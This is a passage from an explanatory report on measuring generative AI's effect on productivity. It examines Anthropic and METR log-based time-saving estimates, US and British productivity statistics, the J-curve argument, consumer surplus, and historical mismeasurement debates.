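or 3.2 percentage points a year for ten years. For the real economy, METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) condenses the calculation to one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up around 11% of the wage bill, and it makes those tasks five times as fast. Since 0.11 × ln(5) is 0.177, the gain is about 1.8 points a year, which is Anthropic's original estimate.

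The logs record the number of conversations about contracts, but not the share of all contracts that people draft with Claude, so Anthropic assumes that this share will reach 100%. Its estimate is therefore of a possible future gain, not of what AI has already done. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019. Under the estimate, that growth could double if everybody used AI as its current users do and the savings were as large as Claude estimates.

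### The revised estimate

Anthropic (2026) updated the calculation in its January report *Economic primitives*, using a million conversations and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples are from November 2025, before several stronger models came out.

The main change is that Anthropic multiplied the gain on each task by the task's success rate, to allow for failure. Claude classified its own work as successful on 67% of tasks in conversations and 49% in API records. Anthropic also tested what happens when slow tasks hold up fast ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and a value below 1 means slow tasks act as bottlenecks.

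| Percentage points added to annual growth | Conversations | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| With bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both adjustments | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If workers can instead shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most (σ = 1.5), the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

The cutoff for counting a task, given in a footnote, affects the estimate more than any of these adjustments. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times would raise the estimate to roughly 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic says it chose the 200 cutoff because that reproduces the earlier result, so getting 1.8 in both versions doesn't confirm the estimate.

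Both cutoffs are odd because they treat a task that appears in 200 of a million conversations as one that AI will speed up for everyone who does it, and a task that appears in 199 as one that AI will never help anyone with.

### One assumption at a time

The economy with two tasks shows how sensitive the method is. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Total | Points a year |
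|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 × ln(5) = 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Claude succeeds 67% of the time | 0.67 × 0.32 = 0.22 | 2.2 |
| A memo really takes 30 minutes without AI, not 60 | 0.20 × ln(2.5) = 0.18 | 1.8 |
| The user checks the memo for 18 minutes after the chat | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.14 | 1.4 |
| AI helps with only half of all memos | 0.10 × ln(5) = 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Meetings are a bottleneck (σ = 0.5) | ln(1 ÷ 0.84) = 0.17 | 1.7 |

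As in surveys, the time a task would take without AI is a guess, but here Claude makes it. Anthropic tested Claude's guesses on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The correlation between the estimated and actual order of the tasks, from shortest to longest, was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers themselves. Claude's result is respectable, since Claude was given only a title and a description. But the correlation measures only order, so doubling all of Claude's estimates would leave it unchanged while raising the estimated productivity gain by more than two fifths. Anthropic found that Claude does tend to overestimate task times.

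Work done outside the chat probably causes a larger error. Claude infers the user's time from the transcript, which doesn't show how long she spent verifying figures or rewriting the text in Word. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss, although many of them tested older models. American workers report working about 1.3 times as fast during the hours they use AI, while Claude's estimates imply five times as fast. The hours workers report on probably include a lot of work around the chat, which may explain much of the difference. The transcripts also omit the time a colleague spends repairing a bad draft.

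The bottleneck row uses the same formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software. Anthropic's original method assumes that people keep spending a fifth of their time on writing and that five times as many memos are worth producing. With σ = 0.5, the result is the same as if people finished their old workload, with the same number of memos, in 84% of the time and used the rest to do more of both tasks in the old proportions. That seems closer to how most offices work, since few people want five times as many memos.

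### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to produce a 20-page appendix to her report in an hour, when writing it by hand would have taken ten. Her client likes the appendix but would have paid for at most an hour and a half of work on it. Based on the log, she seems to have worked ten times as fast, but the value of her hour rose by only half.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such cases "Cadillac tasks" and distinguish three measures of what AI adds. Its effect on the tasks people did before is the smallest, because they chose those tasks without AI. Its effect on the tasks they do now is the largest, because they chose those partly because AI makes them easy. The increase in value is between the two.

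METR thinks Anthropic's formula probably overstates the productivity gain, although starting from an old list of occupational tasks might be expected to understate it. Its reason is that each entry in the list, O\*NET, groups several tasks together. "Prepare reports", for example, covers both a report that a client ordered and an appendix that nobody would have written by hand. The formula can take the time saving for the appendix from the logs and apply it to all reports.

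METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which staff estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI. METR also applied a version of Anthropic's method to 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff. An AI model's estimates implied that they worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. One of them reviewed eight pieces of finished work and counted three and a half that he or she wouldn't have done without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.

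METR treats the range of 1.5 to 13 as a soft upper limit for the real gain. In most of the 34 cases where humans also estimated the time without AI, the model's figure was higher. One reason is that its estimates were for a generic experienced engineer, while people usually work on what they know best. Epoch AI has adapted the method to the published code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and also warns that the method overstates the gain.

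### Favourable cases

People use chatbots for tasks they expect them to do well. A lawyer might draft three simple contracts with Claude and write seven difficult ones herself. If Claude cuts her time on the three by 80%, Anthropic's method applies the same saving to all ten. A success rate of 67% has the same weakness, because it covers only the tasks people chose to try.

Experienced users may also make Claude look more helpful than it would be for a beginner. Anthropic's March report, *Learning Curves* (2026), found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. The estimate assumes that everyone will eventually do as well as the people already in the logs. That may happen with training, but it won't happen through adoption alone.

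In the January sample, 46% of conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal matters. Anthropic doesn't describe removing the coursework and personal conversations from the productivity estimate, so a pupil's homework question may count as time saved in a teacher's job.

The method can also underestimate gains because it leaves out those from tasks that are rare in the logs, better models, companies reorganising around AI, and scientific discoveries. Anthropic suggests for these reasons that its original figure could be close to a lower limit for the long run. But these omissions mostly concern the future, while the errors that inflate the estimate mostly concern how much time AI saves today, so the two don't cancel out in an estimate of what AI has already added.

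OpenAI and Anthropic sell the products whose benefits they are measuring, so both have an interest in the results. Three of the five researchers behind the ChatGPT Enterprise study work for OpenAI, and the other two are professors it paid as contractors. Even so, the researchers state that rapid adoption isn't the same as a productivity transformation, and Anthropic published adjustments that cut its own headline figure by half or more. But outsiders can check very little. OpenAI reports growth relative to June 2025, not the actual amount of use, and it used only a random sample of its public-company customers to protect commercially sensitive information.

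### Linking logs to output

Chatterji et al. propose linking usage logs to measures of output, organisational change and long-run company performance. He et al. have already matched AI logs to pull requests at one software company, and Humlum and Vestergaard have matched survey answers to Danish payroll records. A stronger study would measure AI use, paid hours and output for the same people.

The 100-person consultancy would need to compare its chatbot logs with payroll and a list of the reports each team delivered and invoiced. If the teams that use AI most began to deliver more reports per paid hour, the gain showed up in output. If they delivered the same number in the same hours, either the gain went into quality, other tasks or rest, or there was no gain.

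Private accounts would still be missing, but a provider could survey their users directly. Anthropic (2026) did this for its June report, *Cadences*, which links about 9,700 survey responses to the same people's use of Claude. Of the respondents, 86% said AI had improved the speed of their work, 82% the scope and 69% the quality. The sample isn't representative, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of employed Americans. Anthropic also had no record of what respondents produced, so the study connects one provider's logs to people's opinions.

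### Access by team

AI use and output could be linked merely because productive teams like new tools. To rule that out, a company could decide by lottery which teams get AI first. The consultancy might start half of its teams in January and the rest in July, then compare their output for the months in between. The study by He and colleagues also used different starting dates, but the developers had chosen those dates themselves. Dillon and colleagues assigned Copilot at random, but to individuals rather than whole teams.

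A team's total output reflects both changes to shared work, such as shorter meetings, and the hours that colleagues lose to repairing bad AI drafts. The drawback is that teammates resemble one another, so ten people in one team provide less information than ten people picked at random. The number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the size of a team and *r* is the share of the variation in output that lies between teams. With teams of ten and *r* = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The pilot that needed 2,800 people in each group to detect a 1.5% difference would now need about 5,300. Only a very large employer could run it, or many smaller ones together.

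Teams that have to wait for access may use private chatbots in the meantime or refuse to take part. METR has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because more people would follow the rules. Such experiments suit coding tasks that take a few hours, but they wouldn't show whether a team reorganises its work over a year.

### Asking both sides at one workplace

McKinsey compared executives' estimates of AI use with employees' answers, and Yotzov and colleagues asked executives and employees about productivity. Neither study matched executives with employees from the same workplace, so their answers may differ because the two groups work at different companies.

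A paired survey of employees and managers would be inexpensive. Everyone at the consultancy would report anonymously whether they had used AI that week, on whose account, and how many hours it had saved. Managers would estimate the same figures for their own teams. If 35 employees reported using AI and the managers' estimates added up to 20, the managers would be unaware of at least 15 users. Comparing this difference with each team's output would show whether teams with more hidden use had also produced more. If they had, that would be direct evidence of an attribution gap. The results would still depend on honest answers, so someone other than the employer would have to run the survey.

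### The privacy objection

Workers have good reason to dislike some of these designs. An employer that links chatbot logs to payroll could learn that an analyst finishes her reports in four hours instead of five, but could also read what she asked the chatbot about a difficult client or her own mistakes. People who expect this will do more of their work with ChatGPT on their phones, so studying the logs will make them less complete.

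An independent body could do the linking and publish only totals, as Denmark's statistics office does with payroll records. Anthropic tried something similar with its own logs in spring 2026, when it let three outside research groups, including METR, study about 250,000 conversations each. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the results. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. METR is using the data to estimate how much time coding agents save, and its early results suggest that newer models save more.

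The privacy protection made the research slower and harder to check. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the conversations to catch the mistake. Each new set of results needed a privacy review, so the researchers couldn't keep rewording their questions on the real data. They tested them on a public collection of chats instead. Those chats were more casual than the ones on Claude, and some questions that had worked well on them gave misleading results on the real data.

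Privacy rules would especially complicate research on teams. In its January report, Anthropic excluded groups with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts from its geographic results. If a study of the consultancy required five accounts per team, it would omit a team of ten in which only four people used the company's chatbot, even if the other six were using their own.

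## US national productivity figures and what they leave out

National statistics count what companies sell regardless of how staff produced it, so they don't have the gaps that limit chatbot logs. If hidden AI use had greatly raised what companies sell per hour of work, productivity growth should have picked up by now.

### Growth of 2.1%

Labour productivity at American nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, rose 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the same rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has been slower than in 2024, although more people now use AI. The recent rate equals the average since 1947, though it is higher than the 1.5% a year of 2007 to 2019.

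The quarterly figures vary much more. They are annual rates, meaning the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year.

| Quarter | Earlier estimates | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | | −0.9% |
| Q2 2025 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8%, then 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | | 3.6% |

The Productivity Institute gives the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, which was delayed two months by a 43-day government shutdown. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) gives the March estimate for the fourth quarter. Quartz (2026) reported in June that statisticians had cut their estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, mainly because output was lower than first estimated. By September the figure was back at 0.8%. The two most recent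 figures come from Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which covers the official release of 5 November.

Revisions can also change annual figures. Fortune (2026) gives productivity growth in 2024 as 2.3%, an early estimate that has since been revised to 3.0%. Part of the increase came from lower estimates of hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) explained in March that it had reduced hours for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

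### Who gets the credit for 2025

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing. According to The Decoder, Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and cited GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter.

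The official figures turned out weaker, with productivity growing 2.1% for the year and output at nonfarm businesses rising at an annual rate of only 1.3% in the fourth quarter. The revision to jobs also has a small effect. It removed 403,000 of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls, or about 0.25%, which raises output per job by about the same percentage.

*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recalls Brynjolfsson's prediction that productivity growth would average 1.8% in the 2020s, well above the pace of the decade before. Since the end of 2019 it has averaged 2.2%. But the first three of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't be the only reason growth has exceeded his prediction.

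Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins outside the seven largest technology companies. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, is more hopeful. But she said economists find it hard to link growth to AI investment and that companies "haven't seen the productivity yet", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

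Weak hiring is a rival explanation for faster productivity growth. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calculates in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed, so output per hour grew faster. AI could have reduced the hours companies needed, but they may also have been letting go of staff they had kept on through the last downturn. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) interprets the same gap between output and hours as an emerging structural shift, with AI as one possible cause alongside other efficiency gains and a better allocation of workers.

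The mix of workers has changed too. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* argues that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. The nonfarm figures exclude farm workers but include construction workers. If 1% of all hours worked are lost from jobs with half the average output per hour, measured productivity rises 0.5% even if no worker produces more per hour.

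### Data centres and the residual

Many economists credit investment for recent US economic growth. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related spending accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that the boom has continued, with investment in information processing equipment growing at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

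This spending explains the growth of GDP better than the growth of productivity. A construction company that builds a data centre adds hours worked as well as output. Many of the chips and servers come from abroad, so part of the spending drops out of GDP when statisticians subtract imports.

Investment does raise productivity when it gives each worker more or better equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills and experience, the standard breakdown is

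growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + growth in efficiency

If capital receives 40% of income and capital per hour worked grows by 3%, capital contributes 1.2 percentage points to growth in output per hour. If output per hour grows by 2.1%, the other 0.9 points are the residual, which economists interpret as growth in efficiency. In San Francisco Fed research cited by The Economist, the gains are close to zero after excluding the effect of investment.

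That result is hard to reconcile with a large hidden gain. Fortune (2026) describes time savings from AI as capital deepening, which may fit the systems that companies pay for. But a free chatbot on an analyst's phone is not part of her employer's capital, so any extra output it makes possible belongs in the residual. A residual near zero suggests that this extra output is small, unless something else made companies less efficient at the same time. The residual also includes the errors in all the other figures, so a gain of a few tenths of a point could still be there.

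### Four tenths of a point

The time that American workers say they save with AI gives an idea of how large an effect to look for. In the St. Louis Fed series, it rose from 1.81% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.17% a year later. If workers had turned every saved hour into output that the statistics count, the extra growth over that year would have been

1.0217 ÷ 1.0181 − 1 = 0.0035, or 0.35%

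which is roughly 0.4 percentage points, the difference between the two shares.

Productivity grew 2.2% over the same year in the September figures, so a 0.4-point contribution from AI would be about a sixth of that growth. The real contribution is probably smaller, since some of the saved time goes to rest, to tasks that nobody pays for and to fixing bad AI drafts. It could also be larger, because the survey doesn't count work that software now does without any employee.

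Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to BMO Economics, a Canadian bank's research department. Anthropic first estimated 1.8 points from chatbot logs, assuming that everybody would use AI.

Fortune also cites St. Louis Fed research estimating that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. This estimate can't confirm the 0.4 points, because the economists derived it from the same survey of time savings, not from company output.

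An effect of 0.4 points is small compared with the normal variation in productivity growth. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's database, shows growth of −1.5% in 2022, 2.1% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. The official figure for 2025 is 2.1%, and the gap of 0.2 points, half the size of the AI effect, comes only from the method of averaging. FRED averages the four quarters' growth rates, while the official rate compares the average level of productivity in 2025 with that in 2024.

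How many years of data would reveal the effect? If annual growth typically strays one percentage point from its trend, the average over *n* years typically strays 1 ÷ √*n*. A common standard is that an effect should be at least twice that large, so

*n* = (2 × 1 ÷ 0.4)² = 25 years

An AI effect of one full percentage point would take four years to detect. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes economists know what the trend would have been without AI.

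### British industries with and without AI

Comparing productivity growth across industries can reveal effects of AI that the national total can't. If AI raises output, growth should improve most in industries whose work suits it, such as finance and professional services, even if employers don't know that their staff use it.

McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* finds no meaningful correlation in Britain between an industry's exposure to AI and the change in its productivity growth from its pre-pandemic trend. Retail, water and business support services improved despite low exposure. Productivity in information and communication, which includes software development, grew 4.6% over the latest year, below its pre-pandemic trend of 6.5%.

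This is some evidence against a large hidden gain in Britain, but only weak evidence against a small one, because a single year is short and even the national total is uncertain. Official British figures put productivity growth between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 at 1.1%, while an experimental measure that uses payroll records puts it at 3.0%. British workers can use the same chatbots as Americans, so AI alone is also unlikely to explain any recent American lead.

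### Ten minutes a week

The figures could also be low because companies are spending working time on changes that haven't paid off yet. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The training and reorganisation that a general-purpose technology requires are investments in intangible capital, but the national accounts record few of them. Measured productivity falls while companies make these investments and rises steeply once they pay off, so its path on a chart resembles a J.

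In the example of the 100-person consultancy, staff spend 200 of their 4,000 weekly hours for two years learning to use AI and redesigning how they write reports. An hour of client work still produces $50 of value added in the first year, then $52 in the second and $54 in the third, when the redesign is complete. The "full" figures count each hour of redesign as an investment worth $50.

| | Value added per week | Unrecorded investment | Measured output per hour | Measured growth | Full output per hour | Full growth |
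|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $200,000 | $0 | $50.00 | | $50.00 | |
| Year 1 | $190,000 | $10,000 | $47.50 | −5.0% | $50.00 | 0% |
| Year 2 | $197,600 | $10,000 | $49.40 | +4.0% | $51.90 | +3.8% |
| Year 3 | $216,000 | $0 | $54.00 | +9.3% | $54.00 | +4.0% |

Measured growth is far too low in the first year and far too high in the third. In the second year it is almost right, although the accounts still miss $10,000 a week, because they missed just as much the year before. The general rule is

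measured growth ≈ true growth − change in the share of output that statisticians miss

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to computer hardware and software. After including the intangible investments that went with them, they estimated that efficiency was 15.9% higher than in the official measures by the end of 2017.

For AI, unrecorded investment could easily hide an effect of 0.4 points for a year. At the consultancy, 0.4% of 4,000 hours is 16 hours, or about ten minutes per employee per week. If everyone spent ten minutes more a week on learning and reorganising than the year before, the whole gain would disappear from the statistics. It would stay hidden for a second year only if they added another ten minutes. Software that companies write for themselves fits this pattern less well, because statisticians already count much of its cost as investment.

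The J-curve theory is weak because it can fit almost any growth figure. Low growth can mean that companies are still investing, and high growth that they are now reaping the benefits. Slok said that AI may or may not follow a J-curve. Brynjolfsson believes the United States is now moving from investing to reaping the benefits. If so, official growth figures overstate what AI currently adds. Companies that spent the most time reorganising should also pull ahead of similar companies over the next few years. If they don't, the theory will be hard to defend for AI.

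Futurism describes a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which perceived productivity gains were larger than measured ones. The economists who wrote it suspect a delay before revenue arrives. This pattern, called a J-curve, would produce the gap, but so would users overestimating their gains.

The theory also offers little support for a large hidden gain from personal tool use, which involves hardly any reorganisation.

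### Ninety-seven billion dollars

GDP counts most goods and services at the price buyers pay, so it doesn't change when a free chatbot helps somebody understand a medical letter. It also leaves out most unpaid household work, such as cooking and childcare, even when AI improves it.

AI can lower GDP when it moves work into the home. Say a family used to pay a tax adviser $300 for six hours of work and now fills in its own return with a free chatbot. The family is better off, but GDP falls by $300 unless the adviser finds another client. Measured productivity might not change, because the adviser's six hours disappear along with the $300. The time the family spends on its return isn't counted, because the productivity figures exclude households from both output and hours.

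Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated what AI is worth to consumers in a Wall Street Journal article in August 2025. They asked American adults to choose between keeping generative AI for the next month and going without it in return for money. By varying the amount, researchers can work out the payment at which people would agree to give AI up. The average was $98 a month. With about 82 million users, that makes

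82 million × $98 × 12 months ≈ $96 billion a year

or $97 billion with unrounded figures.

Economists call this value consumer surplus, meaning what a product is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. Asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI is a reasonable way to estimate how much they benefit from it, but people rarely face that choice in real life, so their answers are uncertain. Some may also have asked for more money because they use AI to earn a living.

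The $97 billion can't be added to GDP, because GDP doesn't include the surplus from anything else. Households would pay far more than their water bill to keep tap water, but GDP counts only the bill. A total that included the surplus from chatbots but not from water, antibiotics or the telephone would be inconsistent. Adding the $97 billion could also count some benefits twice. If a lawyer wants $98 to give up ChatGPT mainly because it drafts her contracts, GDP already counts part of that value in her firm's fees.

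The sum is also too small to change the growth figures much, at about 0.3% of 2024's GDP of roughly $29 trillion. If the value of generative AI to consumers was close to zero in 2022, counting it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to growth in each of the next two years. The value has probably risen since, because many more people now use chatbots.

### Better reports at the same price

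The figures also miss some improvements in quality, which is a more serious omission because these affect goods and services that companies sell. McKinsey argues that AI often raises quality more than it saves time, and that official statistics capture such improvements imperfectly.

How much this matters for national growth depends on the buyer. Other companies buy most of the consultancy's reports as inputs to their own production. If a better report helps a furniture maker cut waste, GDP includes the benefit when the company produces more furniture with the same inputs. Statisticians then credit the furniture industry with a gain that began at the consultancy. GDP is too low only when the improved service goes directly to consumers, government or buyers abroad, or counts as an investment.

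For missed quality improvements to hide a recent rise in productivity growth, the price index must also miss more than it did before. If it has always missed a 2% annual improvement in reports and AI raises that improvement to 2.5%, the statistics already understated growth by 2 points and now understate it by 2.5, so they miss only half a point of the recent change.

The figures can also overstate productivity gains. If a company replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot that gives worse answers, it may serve the same number of customers with fewer hours of work. Measured productivity then rises by too much unless statisticians adjust for the decline in quality.

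Rapid inflation makes productivity growth harder to measure. The price index for the output of nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 7.4% in the second quarter of 2026. If the true rate had been 7.0%, real output and productivity would have grown 0.4 points faster, as much as AI's expected effect over a whole year.

### An omission has to grow

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. American productivity growth slowed from nearly 3% a year in 1995–2004 to less than half that in the following decade, just as smartphones, search engines and social media spread. Many people suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of free digital services.

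Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf replied in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They agreed that the statistics missed a lot, but pointed out that this was also true before 2004. Price indexes had understated how quickly computers and related equipment improved, and American factories made more of this equipment in the earlier period. As a hypothetical example, measured growth might fall from 3.0% to 1.5%, with statisticians missing 0.5 points a year before the slowdown and 0.3 points after it. The corrected rates would then be 3.5% and 1.8%, and the slowdown would grow from 1.5 points to 1.7. With more careful calculations, the three economists also found that correcting for mismeasured equipment made the slowdown in labour productivity worse.

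They argued that free services such as web search and photo sharing make people more productive in their leisure time. This makes people better off, but it doesn't mean that companies produce more per hour.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Syverson tested whether the slowdown reflected a failure to measure gains from digital technology. He calculated that American GDP in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher without the slowdown. Existing estimates of the internet's value to consumers fell far short of that. If mismeasurement explained even a modest part of the missing output, the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to grow several times as fast as the official figures showed. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology.

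Syverson also compared total US income with total measured output. If companies pay people to make products that they then give away, the wages should count as income even though there are no sales to count as output. Income had indeed exceeded measured output since 2004, but the gap opened before productivity slowed, and it reflected high profits rather than the wages of people who made free products.

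Mismeasurement is a more plausible explanation for AI than it was for the internet, because almost nobody used generative AI before November 2022, so whatever value the statistics miss from it must have grown from nearly nothing. But the missed value would also have to be large. If the statistics miss 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, all of it in industries that produce a third of business output, those industries' true growth must exceed their measured growth by 1.2 points every year. That isn't impossible for law firms, banks and consultancies, since the quality of their services is hard to measure, but the claim would need evidence that AI improves those services that quickly.

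In 2015 economists had a large shortfall in productivity growth to explain, whereas today growth is close to its long-run average. Only the acceleration that many AI users expect is missing. If the expected effect is no more than about 0.4 percentage points a year, economists don't need hidden output or faulty price indexes to explain why they can't see it.

### Computers after 1987

People who expect productivity growth to accelerate often cite Solow's remark from 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." At that time, American productivity had been growing by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. From 1995 the rate nearly doubled, and it stayed high for about a decade.

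The history of computers is better evidence that a new technology's gains arrive late than that statistics can't detect them. When computers finally raised output, the official figures rose too. Statisticians were also improving their methods over that period. In 1999 they began to count software as investment, which added a little to measured growth, but most of the upturn didn't depend on that change.

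Part of Solow's puzzle had the same explanation as the missing AI effect today. In the 1980s, computers were a small share of the equipment companies owned, so even a very good return on them could add little to the growth of the whole economy.

The comparison with the 1990s fails in other ways. Much of that decade's upturn came from the American computer industry itself, which produced far better machines and chips with each hour of work. Today factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips for AI, and their productivity counts toward Taiwan's figures. Companies in the 1990s also bought computers and built new systems around them, as large retailers did with their warehouses and deliveries. Chatbots spread much faster because individuals could start using them without a budget, but as a result many companies haven't reorganised anything. However, AI agents can complete whole tasks on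 their own, which the office computers of the 1980s could not, so some gains may come without a long period of learning new habits.

A single precedent is a poor guide to timing. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026), the founder of an AI company, expects AI to show up in the productivity data after five to eight years, compared with about fifteen for computers, because he thinks each new technology spreads faster than the one before. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that would be between late 2027 and late 2030. An upturn as large as the one in the 1990s would add more than a percentage point a year to productivity growth, enough to stand out from normal variation within about four years.
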